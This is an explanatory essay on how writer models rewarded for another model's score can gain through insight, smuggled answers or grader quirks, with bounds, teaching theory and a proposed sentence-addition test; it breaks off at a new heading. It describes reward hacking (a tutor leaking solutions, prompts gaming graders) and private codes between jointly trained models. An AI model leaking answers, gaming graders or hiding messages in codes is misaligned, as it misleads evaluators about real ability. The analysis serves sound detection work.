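# Telling insight from smuggled answers when one model is rewarded for another model's gains

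## One model writes, another is scored: where the gain can come from

A language model answers a question by continuing the text it has received, so changing the text before the question often changes the answer. Researchers use this to get better results from a model without altering it. They have a second model write the preceding text and reward it according to how well the first model then scores. This saves people from writing instructions by hand, and it works on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders cannot modify. The reward is the method's weak point because the score rises both when the text conveys some understanding of the problem and when it contains the answers.

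A few terms recur throughout. The *writer* is the model, or the search procedure around a model, that produces the text and earns the reward. The *reader* is the model whose score counts. The text itself is the *prefix*, whether it takes the form of a hint, advice, an explanation or a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question). A *grader* marks each of the reader's outputs right or wrong; it is usually a short program that compares the final answer with a stored one, and sometimes another language model. The *gain* is the reader's score with the prefix minus its score without it:

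gain(q, z) = E[R(q, y) | q, z] − E[R(q, y) | q]

Here q is the question, z the prefix, y the reader's output, and R the grader's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a reader may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. E is the expected value, which here means the share of attempts that succeed in the long run. The gain for a whole task is the average gain over its questions. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as useful if expected accuracy is higher with it than without it.

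The subtraction needs a fair baseline, because a poor one makes the new text look better than it is. Models in use nearly always run with some instructions, so researchers often compare one text with another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), an analysis of three prompt optimizers, subtracts the accuracy before an edit from the accuracy after it, on a fixed set of questions. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses the plain question as the baseline on most of its tasks, adding a short note on answer format if the question lacks one, so a new prompt can gain less from formatting alone.

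The arrangement goes by several names. A prompt optimizer looks for one set of instructions that serves a whole task. A hint writer writes a nudge toward the solution of a single hard problem, as in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An advisor model adds advice to each query. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attaches such advisors to commercial models. A tutor talks with a simulated student, which then tries the problem again. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trains one. An explanation writer receives a problem with its solution and writes out the reasoning between them for another model to train on, as in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025).

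Some writers improve by search. GEPA, a prompt optimizer tested in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It runs the reader with one of them on a few training questions, then gives the transcripts and the grader's feedback to a language model that proposes a rewrite. If the reader scores higher on those questions with the rewrite, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. The candidate with the best validation score becomes the final prompt. Other writers improve by reinforcement learning. A program samples several texts from the writer, scores each one by how the reader then performs, and adjusts the writer's weights to make the better-scoring texts more likely. This training includes no examples of good texts, so the writer learns whatever the scoring rule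 rewards.

### Design choices that decide what can leak

These systems differ in how many questions are used to reward a single prefix. A prefix rewarded on one question needs to contain only one answer to reach the maximum score, while a prompt rewarded on five hundred would need five hundred. Only the questions used to compute the reward count, however many the task contains. Singhal and colleagues show their writer ten of the reader's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and reward it with the reader's accuracy on those same ten questions. The attempts marked right already show their answers, and a prompt that listed all ten answers would have earned nearly the full reward, with no penalty during training. But such a list cannot explain the 16.8 points that the trained writer's prompts added on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, because the reported accuracy comes from other questions.

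Writers also differ in what they see. *Privileged information* is information that the writer has but the reader will lack when tested, such as a worked solution. The hint writer of Xia and colleagues sees the question, one of the reader's failed attempts and a reference solution. The hint writer in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sees the question and a reference solution, but no failed attempt. It writes hints at three levels of detail and is instructed never to reveal the final answer. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a teacher model sees the correct answer and writes the advice, but it may not name the value the answer should contain. An advisor then learns to produce such advice from the input alone.

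The last choice is when the reader has the text. If the prefix is present when the reader answers, a leaked answer directly raises the reported score. Other systems use the text only during the reader's training and remove it for the test. The damage there is less direct, because the reader learns to exploit help that it won't have later. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of models that learn from privileged copies of themselves, defines leakage this way, as shortcuts that the student learns in training but that are missing at test time.

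| System | A prefix serves | The writer sees | The reader has the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | a whole task | ten marked attempts | when it answers |
| Asawa and colleagues | one question | the question, sometimes a first attempt | when it answers |
| Qu and colleagues | one question | the question | in training and when it answers |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | one question | the conversation so far | when it answers |
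| Xia and colleagues | one question | the question, a failed attempt, the solution | only in training |
| Cetin and colleagues | one question | the question and the solution | only in training |

### Three prefixes, one score

An invented example shows why the score alone is weak evidence of where a gain came from. Suppose the question is *x + y = 7 and x³ + y³ = 133; what is x² + y²?* The answer is 29. A small reader is marked correct in 20% of attempts. Three writers each supply a prefix, and each prefix on its own raises that rate to 60%.

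One prefix reads: "Do not solve for x and y. Express everything through their sum and their product." The reader expands (x + y)³ into x³ + y³ + 3xy(x + y), which gives 343 = 133 + 21xy, so xy = 10 and x² + y² = 49 − 20 = 29. It still makes occasional arithmetic mistakes, which is why it scores 60% rather than 100%.

Another reads: "Work carefully. The result is the tenth prime number." A reader that can count primes gets 29 without doing any algebra, but a small reader miscounts in four attempts out of ten.

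The remaining prefix reads: "Put the final number, and nothing else, in a box on the last line." The reader was already solving the problem in 60% of its attempts without this prefix, but two thirds of its correct solutions ended in a sentence such as "so the squares come to twenty-nine", from which the grader's program extracts nothing. The prefix fixed the formatting but didn't change how often the reader solved the problem.

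All three writers earn the same 40 points. If the question changes to x + y = 5 and x³ + y³ = 35, the answer becomes 13, and the advice about sums and products still helps. This advice is *insight*, content that also helps on questions whose answers the writer could not have put into the text. The remark about the tenth prime no longer helps and may hurt, since it points to 29. Its gain on the original question was an *answer leak*, a gain that arises because the text states, implies or encodes the answers that the grader checks. The instruction about the box exploits a *quirk*, a peculiarity of one reader or grader that raises the score without better problem solving. It works only with this grader and a reader that has this habit, but it still works on the new question, so testing on new questions does not reveal the quirk as it does the leak.

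Each kind occurs in practice. One problem in Qu and colleagues is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint from their writer model is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors, with an example that uses a different number. This hint would work for any problem of the type.

The best evidence for the quirk comes from Giummarra and colleagues, who ran GEPA on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as reader, accuracy on questions not used in the search rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt told the reader to output only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice letters in the answer key's format. The share of outputs with a boxed answer that the grader could parse rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the improvement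 mainly to putting answers in a form the grader accepts. A second reader, Qwen3.8-27B, gained 7.6 points from a prompt of its own, and nearly all of that gain remained when the comparison covered only requests that had returned a response. This comparison rules out timeouts as the cause, but not formatting.

Some texts are hard to classify. Singhal and colleagues print one prompt from their writer's training. It forbids the reader to say "I guess" or "it's too complex" and requires it to trace every step, but it contains no information about any particular problem. The reader was a model set to low reasoning effort, and an order not to give up may have offset that setting. Whether to call this better problem solving or a quirk of a reader that stops early depends on whether other readers also benefit.

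The line between insight and leak is also blurry. Xia and colleagues contrast the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" with one that gives the factorization x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). The second hint does not state the roots, but it completes the step on which the reader was stuck. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such partial hints. They reworded worked solutions to remove the final answer, then showed the same models a growing share of each solution, either its opening portion or a random selection of its words. Accuracy climbed smoothly with the share shown, even for models that scored near zero unaided, although the opening portion helped little until most of the solution was visible. A text can therefore imply an answer it never states, and a filter that searches for the answer as a string would let every one of those hints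 through.

### How a writer comes to hold the answer

The simplest possibility is that the writer was given the answer. Hint writers and explanation writers often receive the solution by design, and *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimizer that reads training examples can copy their answers into the prompt. An instruction to keep the answer secret is a weak safeguard. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while holding a secret, and other models tried to guess it from the story. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed right for 87% of DeepSeek's stories, more often than DeepSeek did with its own (78%). The same outside guessers did no better than chance on stories by a GPT model, and small Llama models leaked nothing detectable, so the effect varies a great deal between writers. A story is also less constrained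 than a two-line hint. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a writer who can see the solution will lean toward it in its wording without trying to cheat.

A writer may also have memorized the answer in training. Questions and answers from public benchmarks circulate on the web and end up in training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The writer can then recall the answer from the question alone, without a solution in its instructions.

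In the remaining case, the writer solves the question itself and passes on the answer, so it needs neither an answer key nor a leaked benchmark. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can earn a high reward under their scheme by learning to solve the problem, although the text it then produces is not the kind they want. They therefore tell the writer not to reveal the solution and have another model check its output for the answer. The incentive to solve the problem is greatest when the writer is more capable than the reader, but a small writer can also do it on easy tasks. For example, Asawa and colleagues trained one advisor to help a larger model write book reviews of the right length, and its advice included a finished one-sentence review of *Frankenstein*.

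By this route, a leak can keep raising the reader's score on new questions, which a leak in a fixed text cannot do. A system prompt containing fifty answers doesn't help with a fifty-first question, so its score overstates how much the reader has improved. A writer that composes a new prefix for every question can solve the new question too and leak that answer. The pair may then answer correctly on every test, which is fine for some purposes. But the gain measures what the writer can do, and a user could have asked the writer directly. The reader has learned nothing that would help it without the writer, or on a problem the writer cannot solve.

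Training makes this confusion worse, because a reward computed from the reader's score is the same whether a 40-point gain comes from a leaked answer or from insight. Stating an answer is usually easier than explaining how to find one, so reinforcement will tend to favour leaking. The tutor model trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues is the clearest case. When it was rewarded only for the student's success, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of its conversations, up from 29.3% before training, and the student's improvement after a conversation rose from 11.3 points to 36.2.

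## How much of an answer key fits into a short text

The tutor that gave away its solutions had a whole conversation in which to do it, but many prefixes are only a sentence or two long. A prefix that short can still contain the answer if it serves a single question, but it has little room for the answers if it serves hundreds.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of k options takes log₂ k bits, so a four-option question has a two-bit answer, and a key to N questions takes N log₂ k bits. Language models read the prefix as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 16.6 bits for a typical vocabulary of 100,000. The key to a test of 198 four-option questions takes 396 bits, so it could fit in 24 tokens, about the length of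 an ordinary sentence.

Half of an answer key takes half the space. A reader that guesses at random gets 25% of the test right, and twelve tokens that carried 99 of the answers would raise its score to 62.5%. A key takes even less space if some letters are correct more often than others, because N log₂ k applies only when every option is equally likely. If C is the right letter for 40% of the questions, the advice to choose C when in doubt raises a guessing reader's score by 15 percentage points.

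But 24 tokens is the minimum, and an ordinary reader would need far more. A code that short has to give each of the 4¹⁹⁸ possible keys (a number with 120 digits) its own sequence of tokens, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. To answer question 57, for example, the reader would have to know the question's number, treat the tokens as the digits of a number in base 100,000, convert that number to base 4 and read off the 57th digit.

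Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a reader built for the purpose could do something similar. They construct a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that has memorized a large pool of questions and has a separate prompt for every possible set of N questions from the pool. Given the prompt for one set, it answers those N questions correctly and all the others wrongly. By their formula, a prompt of about 86 tokens is enough to make the score on 198 questions 95 points higher than the score on the whole pool. But they set this network's weights to decode these prompts, whereas a writer usually faces a reader that someone else trained for other purposes.

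There is experimental evidence on fixed readers. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given string. The main test models came from the Pythia family and are small by current standards. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the search never found a prompt shorter than the string, and it did no better on sentences from news articles that appeared after the models' training. It did find shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations, because the model had stored those quotations and could reproduce them from a few tokens. The search could have missed shorter prompts, though a different search method gave the same pattern.

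An answer key is close to a random string, so unless a fixed reader memorized the test in training, it needs the key more or less written out. A current model could probably follow instructions for unpacking a mildly compressed key, such as one with two answers per character. But the instructions also take up space, and each decoding step can introduce an error.

A written-out key is long because the reader usually sees a question without its number, so each entry must include enough of the question's wording for the reader to recognize it. At six tokens of wording and two for the answer and a separator, 198 entries take 1,584 tokens, 66 times the floor, and anyone who opens the prompt will notice them. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of question–answer pairs a given transformer can reliably take from a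 prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A plain list already achieves proportional growth, so a better code can only increase the number of pairs per token by a constant factor. The limit on that number depends on how much a small change in the input can change the network's output, and the theorem gives no practical value for it.

The reader also has to find the right entry in the list. Yu and colleagues took 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compressed each solution into a hint about a tenth as long. LLaMA-70B solved 30 problems unaided, 75 when each problem came with its own hint, and 59 when all 90 hints were in one prompt. Across the four models in the experiment, the combined prompt kept between 60% and 79% of the gain from individual hints. In one failure, the model applied a counting method from another problem's hint to a question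 about logarithms. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, copying answers into the prompt did not help. The reader's answer recall was 0.92 with or without them, even on the 24 questions they came from.

### From counting to a guarantee

So far the writer has put answers into the text on purpose, but a search can get a similar effect by luck. Suppose a reader only guesses, and each prefix changes its guesses. A search that tries enough prefixes will find one that makes the guesses happen to fit the questions at hand, even though the text contains no identifiable answer. The advantage disappears on new questions.

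Learning theory covers deliberate keys and lucky fits together, with an upper limit on how much worse a prefix can do on new questions than on those that guided the search. The simplest version treats all prefixes alike. There are V^L possible prefixes of L tokens. With n questions, and except with a small probability δ, every one of them satisfies

gap ≤ √[(L ln V + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A lucky fit is more likely when there are more possible prefixes and less likely when there are more questions. This formula agrees with the bit count. For 24 tokens and 198 questions, with δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of up to 0.84. A perfect smuggled key would take a guessing reader to 100% on the old questions and leave it at 25% on new ones, a gap of 0.75, which is within the bound, as it must be.

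Most of those V^L sequences are gibberish. The PAC-Bayes approach ("probably approximately correct", combined with a Bayesian prior) uses this fact. Before seeing any question, one divides a total probability of 1 among all possible prefixes, and this division is the prior. If the search then settles on a prefix with a large prior probability, few others were as plausible, so luck can have contributed little. If the prior probability was tiny, the search may have picked the prefix from an enormous number of candidates, and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. In general, the penalty is the KL divergence between the distribution over prefixes after the search and the prior. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are equal. For a single chosen prefix z, it equals −ln P(z), where P(z) is the prior probability of z.

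Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, let a language model supply the prior. P(z) is then the probability the model gives to the text, multiplied up token by token, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ √[(−ln P(z) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Each added token lowers P(z), and an unexpected token lowers it more than an expected one, so short, natural prompts get the smallest penalty.

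They tested the formula on image classification. The reader was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and the prompt was a set of short texts, one for each class. A greedy search built these texts token by token, trying all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary at each step and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors on the training images. LLaMA-7B supplied the prior. The figures below are error rates and upper limits on error for the larger CLIP model. The ImageNet prompts are handwritten, and the others come from the search.

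| Images | Training error | Test error | Limit, all prompts alike | Limit, language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| fMoW | 51.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These limits are close to the true errors by the standards of the field, where many such limits exceed 100%. Another experiment bears more directly on smuggling. They replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which follow no pattern, so a prompt can match them only by carrying the labels themselves. Accuracy on training and test images fell together, so the search had found no way to store the false labels in five tokens per class. But CLIP can't follow an instruction such as "the picture with the red barn is a frog", so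 a language model might make better use of an answer key than CLIP did.

### A worked example

If a language model assigns a 30-token prompt a probability of about 5% per token, each token contributes 3 nats, and −ln P(z) is 90. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is √(101.9 / 1,999), or about 0.23. If all 30-token prompts are instead equally probable and the vocabulary size V is 100,000, the bound is 0.42.

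At most e⁹⁰ prompts can be as probable as this one, so choosing among them conveys at most 90 nats, or 130 bits. That is enough to spell out 65 four-option answers, which would add at most 6.5 points on 1,000 questions. The lucky search gains more from the same 130 bits by slightly improving its guesses on every question, so the bound has to allow 23 points.

With 24 questions, the same prompt has a bound of 1.45, which gives no information because no gap can exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at 50 questions and falls to 0.05 at about 21,000.

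Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to improve the bound for small samples, which are common in prompt writing. They used the language model to estimate a prompt's probability given a sentence about the task. For a hate-speech classifier, that sentence lowered the negative log probability of the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 nats to 26.9. They then searched for a prompt that minimized the bound itself, using 150 to 300 examples. The search produced "Is this hate speech?", at 17.4 nats, with an upper limit of 46.8% on the error and a measured test error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt at 83.3 nats, for which the limit exceeded 100% and the test error was 14.1%. The difference in test error is within the margin of uncertainty, but the shorter prompt did no worse.

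Madras and colleagues write that the earlier method yields nothing useful below about 1,000 examples. This is too strong, because Akinwande and colleagues still had a limit of 63% on the error for CIFAR-10 with 20 images per class, or 200 in all. But the true error was 13.8%, and a limit several times the true error is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular prompt.

Measured gaps are much smaller than the bounds allow. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. Of the twelve prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each got one fewer test question right. Lumer and colleagues, using 24 training questions, saw a larger drop in one run, where the gain fell from 0.202 on validation questions to 0.079 on held-out questions,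 which were used neither to write nor to select the text.

Held-out questions also give a stronger guarantee than the bound. Once the prompt is final, it is the only candidate, so the term for the number of prompts drops out of the first formula, and 1,000 held-out questions limit the error in the measured score to about 4 points. The bound is mainly useful when no questions can be held out, or as a penalty during the search.

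Both formulas assume that the new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they guarantee nothing about geometry for a prompt tuned on school algebra. They also assume that the reader was trained independently of the questions. Akinwande and colleagues note that the bound can fail if CLIP saw the training images during its own training, and it can fail in the same way for a language model that has memorized a benchmark. A short, natural sentence telling that model to recall the published key would take few nats to encode and could greatly raise its score on the old questions. If the model that supplies the prior has memorized the key, it will assign even the key itself a high probability, as it does natural text.

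A small gap does not show what the prompt contains. The instruction to put the answer in a box passes easily because it is short, natural and as effective on new questions as on old ones. A prompt that held the answers to 30 of 1,000 questions would also pass, since those answers can't change the score by more than 3 points. The bound limits how much of a gain can come from fitting particular questions, but it gives no reason to call the rest insight.

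### When a length limit helps

A length limit restricts how much of an answer key a text can hold, because all the questions share the text's capacity. A prefix of 100 tokens at 3 nats each conveys at most 433 bits. Across 1,000 four-option questions, that is less than half a bit per question on average, while each answer needs two. Penalizing the search for every nat, as in the experiments above, tightens the limit further, but it also penalizes legitimate long prompts that contain definitions or facts about the task.

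With ten questions, as in the reward that Singhal and colleagues used, the same prefix can hold 43 bits per question, and a length limit strict enough to keep the answers out would also rule out any useful prompt. A hint for a single question can use all 433 bits. A four-option answer takes only one letter, and an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes ten bits and fits into one token of a large vocabulary.

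A short text can lead a model to the answer without stating it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and searched for a short string that, placed before the passage, would make a model continue with a chosen token. With at most ten tokens, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the passage's true next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was any of the 75 most likely tokens. Sometimes four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. The models, such as Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, are old and did no reasoning before they answered, so the percentages may not hold for newer models, but a search that targets one question at a time clearly needs very little text.

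For single questions, a length limit even works against insight. The advice "Express everything through their sum and their product" takes eight words, while the answer it leads to is "29", so any limit short enough to exclude the answer would also exclude the advice.

Tasks with long answers are an exception. Yu and colleagues prove that for any transformer, once the required output is long enough, there are outputs that no short prompt can produce, because possible outputs outnumber short prompts. A twenty-token hint therefore can't specify an arbitrary thousand-token program. This protects a task only if the grader checks the whole output. If the grader compares only the final number, a hint needs to contain only that number, however long the solution is.

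A limit on each prefix also doesn't restrict how much a trained writer can store in its weights. A hint writer can memorize the answers to thousands of training questions and release them one at a time, a few bits per hint. The full answer key would appear only if someone collected the hints.

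## The rule against private codes in the theory of teaching

A hint needs only a few bits to convey one answer if the reader can decode it. If the writer and reader share a code, a hint that looks like harmless advice may still give the answer. Such a *private code* works only between that writer and that reader. Learning theorists ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to work out how few examples a good teacher needs.

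The theory of teaching replaces the writer with a teacher, the reader with a learner, and prose with labelled examples. Suppose one doctor wants to tell another which foods make a patient ill. The list has eight foods. Every patient tolerates five of them, including rice and apples, but a patient may react to any combination of the other three (nuts, milk and eggs) or to none of them. Each possible set of harmful foods is a *concept*, and the eight possible sets together are the *concept class*, which both doctors know. The teacher may show only foods with their true labels, such as "milk is harmful", and the learner must then name the concept.

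A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever concept needs the most examples. Here it is three, because omitting nuts, milk or eggs always leaves two concepts possible.

With a code, one example is enough to identify the concept. The doctors number the foods and the concepts from 1 to 8 and agree that each food stands for the concept with the same number. "Rice is safe" might then mean that the patient reacts to milk and eggs. A third doctor who overhears this learns nothing, since rice is safe for everyone. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) call such an advance agreement a coding trick, though they add that the field has no generally accepted definition of it.

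### The Goldman–Mathias condition

Teaching sets leave no room for coding tricks, because they work for any learner who discards the concepts that contradict the examples. But they can be very inefficient. If a patient reacts to at most one of n foods, the class consists of the empty set and n singletons (sets with one member). One example is enough to identify a harmful food. But to convey the simplest concept, that the patient has no allergy, the teacher must go through all n foods, since after n − 1 safe ones the last could still be harmful.

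Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, avoided such oddities by letting the teacher choose examples for one particular learner. That made codes possible again, so they needed a rule against them. Under their rule, a learner who names concept C after seeing the teacher's examples must still name C when someone adds more examples that are true of C. Later work cites this rule from the 1996 journal version. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) calls it the "gold standard" for keeping hidden channels out. Zilles and colleagues describe it as a game in which a third party may add any number of true examples before the learner sees the set.

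The rule excludes the doctors' code. Suppose "rice is safe" stands for an allergy to milk and eggs, and "apples are safe" for an allergy to nuts. Both statements are true of both patients. If the original message is "rice is safe" and the third party adds "apples are safe", the learner must still name milk and eggs. If the original message is "apples are safe" and the third party adds "rice is safe", the learner must still name nuts. The learner sees the same two statements in both cases, so it cannot answer correctly in both.

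Two concepts *clash* when each fits the examples that the teacher uses for the other. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) introduced *non-clashing teaching*, in which the teacher may choose any true examples as long as no two concepts clash. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* that this requirement is equivalent to the Goldman–Mathias condition, under which adding true examples must not change the learner's answer. If two concepts clash, their combined examples would require the learner to give two different answers. If none clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits everything it has received and whose own examples are all included. At most one concept qualifies, and further true examples don't change which one it is.

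Among models that meet the condition, non-clashing teaching therefore needs the fewest examples for the hardest concept in the class, because every such model uses non-clashing sets of examples and can't do better than the best of them. For the patient with at most one allergy, the teacher names the harmful food if there is one and otherwise shows nothing, so teaching takes at most one example however many foods there are. The learner can safely take the absence of an example to mean "no allergy" because the third party can only add that certain foods are safe, which can't be mistaken for the message for an allergy.

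Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, studied networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each concept is a point together with its direct neighbours. They proved that two examples always suffice for non-clashing teaching, down from the previous limit of five. Nobody yet knows whether non-clashing teaching can ever need more examples than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class of concepts is to learn from random examples.

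### Is the condition too weak or too strict?

For the original eight foods, non-clashing teaching needs two examples, one fewer than the teaching dimension. The saving comes from a scheme that covers milk and eggs with a single example, leaving the other for nuts. There are two such schemes, which differ only in that milk and eggs trade places:

| The patient reacts to | One scheme | The other scheme |
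|---|---|---|
| neither | milk is safe | eggs are safe |
| milk only | eggs are safe | milk is harmful |
| eggs only | eggs are harmful | milk is safe |
| both | milk is harmful | eggs are harmful |

Neither scheme contains a clash, so both meet the condition. But "eggs are safe" means a milk allergy in one and no allergy in the other, and a learner who doesn't know which scheme is in use can't tell which is meant. Fallat and colleagues argue that agreeing on the scheme in advance is a form of collusion. They propose a stricter rule, under which no other valid scheme may use the same collection of example sets. This excludes both columns of the table, so teaching milk and eggs takes two examples again.

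Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, proves that for some classes of n concepts, non-clashing teaching needs one example and recursive teaching needs about log₂ n. In recursive teaching, the learner first considers the concepts that are easiest to identify and considers others only when the examples rule out the easier ones. For finite classes, recursive teaching is as efficient as the stricter rule allows if that rule must also hold for every part of the class. Nearly all of the saving in Simon's classes therefore depends on an agreement that the Goldman–Mathias condition permits.

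Zilles and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that the condition forbids some sensible teaching. For example, three children aged 8, 12 and 16 want to enter a cinema with a minimum age. Told only that the eight-year-old can't go in, most people would guess that the twelve-year-old can, since a helpful speaker would otherwise have mentioned the older child. Told only that the sixteen-year-old can go in, they would guess that the twelve-year-old can't. Both guesses are sensible without a secret agreement. Yet both statements are true whether the minimum age is 12 or 16, so the two cases clash and the condition forbids teaching them this way. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, note that several recent papers treat the condition as unnatural in some applications and replace it with others.

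This objection matters for hints because a good hint also depends on what it leaves out. The hint "Express everything through their sum and their product" helps partly because the writer picked it from many true remarks about the problem.

### Training the teacher and the student together

In the theory, a private code requires an agreement, but neural networks can arrive at one through training alone. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) showed this with a teacher network and a student network. The teacher received a concept and the student's latest guess, then chose the next example. The student's guess after two examples counted as its answer.

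When the teacher and student networks trained together to reduce the student's error, they worked like an encoder and a decoder. Any example could come to stand for any concept, so a picture of a giraffe could mean "dog". The alternative was to train the student first, on random examples of each concept, and then keep its weights fixed while the teacher learned which examples worked best on it.

In one task, the student had to find the edges of a rectangle from two points. It succeeded under both kinds of training, so its score could not be used to tell them apart, but the examples differed. A teacher with a fixed student gave points near opposite corners, as people tend to do, whereas the points from joint training had no clear relation to the rectangle.

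In another task, the concepts were properties such as "red" or "red circle", and the obvious strategy is to show two pictures that share only the required properties. The teacher with a fixed student did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. For categories of animals, the sensible choice is two animals whose closest common category is the target, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape". The teacher with a fixed student always chose such pairs, but the jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time.

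Milli and colleagues also tried the fixed-student teacher's examples on people. In a task with lines of different lengths, participants identified 18% of the concepts correctly, compared with 8% for a group that saw random examples. For the picture concepts, they classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71%. The differences are statistically significant but small, partly because people had their own expectations and, for example, gave colour too much weight. No group saw examples from joint training, so the experiment doesn't measure how poorly people would learn from a private code.

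A language model that reads the writer's text and stays fixed while the writer trains is like the fixed student. This reader learned its responses mostly from text by people, so the writer has to use meanings the reader has already learned. This makes a private code less likely, but one-sided tricks are still possible because a search can find strange or even unreadable prompts that happen to steer the reader.

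Systems that train a hint writer and a solver together lack this protection. Starting with a solver that already understands ordinary language may not prevent a private code. In a further experiment, Milli and colleagues trained the student on random examples before joint training, and the resulting examples were no more readable than those from joint training alone. Their networks were small and had no prior knowledge of language, so a large language model may keep ordinary meanings for longer. Still, the experiment suggests that readability depends on whether the reader continues to adapt to the writer, whatever the reader knew at the outset.

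### Adding sentences to a prefix

The Goldman–Mathias condition suggests a test for prefixes. This is an inference from the theory, which deals with labelled examples and proves nothing about prose. The tester adds true but irrelevant sentences to the prefix and checks whether the gain survives. Extra text can distract a model even when no code is involved, so the baseline needs the same sentences. With s for the added sentences, the gain to compare with the original one is

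gain(q, z, s) = E[R(q, y) | q, z, s] − E[R(q, y) | q, s]

Suppose a reader answers a multiple-choice question correctly 25% of the time unaided and 65% of the time with a hint. Adding three sentences in both cases lowers these rates to 23% and 60%. The gain from the hint falls only from 40 points to 37, so it hardly depends on the surrounding text. If the rate with the hint drops to 25% instead, the gain is only 2 points. One possible explanation is that the hint conveyed the answer through its number of sentences, with two meaning option B, and the reader could no longer decode it once three more were added.

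A moderate loss is harder to interpret because hints without any code can also lose some of their effect among other text, as happened when Yu and colleagues combined all of theirs in one prompt. A useful comparison is an ordinary hint written by a person, of similar length and with the same additions. The added sentences should not offer competing advice. The remark that one could solve for y and substitute is true, but it might distract the reader from a good hint about sums and products, just as extra facts about the cinema would undo a sensible guess.

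The choice of sentences also determines which codes the test can find. Remarks about the weather would disrupt a code based on length or position, but not one in which the word "elegant" stands for option C. The proof about clashes suggests that the examples the teacher uses for a different concept would work better. For prefixes, this means taking sentences from the writer's hints to other questions with different answers and keeping those that are true and irrelevant here. If the hints contain a code, the reader then receives two conflicting signals. The theoretical condition covers every possible true addition, but a tester can try only a few, so a code may survive by luck. A writer and reader that train with such additions could also learn a code that still works when they are present.

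Even a perfect version of the test would miss a prefix that gives the answer openly. "The answer is 29" works just as well after a remark about triangles, and so does a prefix that calls the result the tenth prime number. The theory allows this because the teacher's task is to convey the whole concept, and a complete list of harmful foods does that. But when a hint is for a single question, the answer is all there is to convey. An instruction to put the final number in a box also passes, because it exploits a quirk of the grader without using a code.

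## Testing on topics the writer never saw

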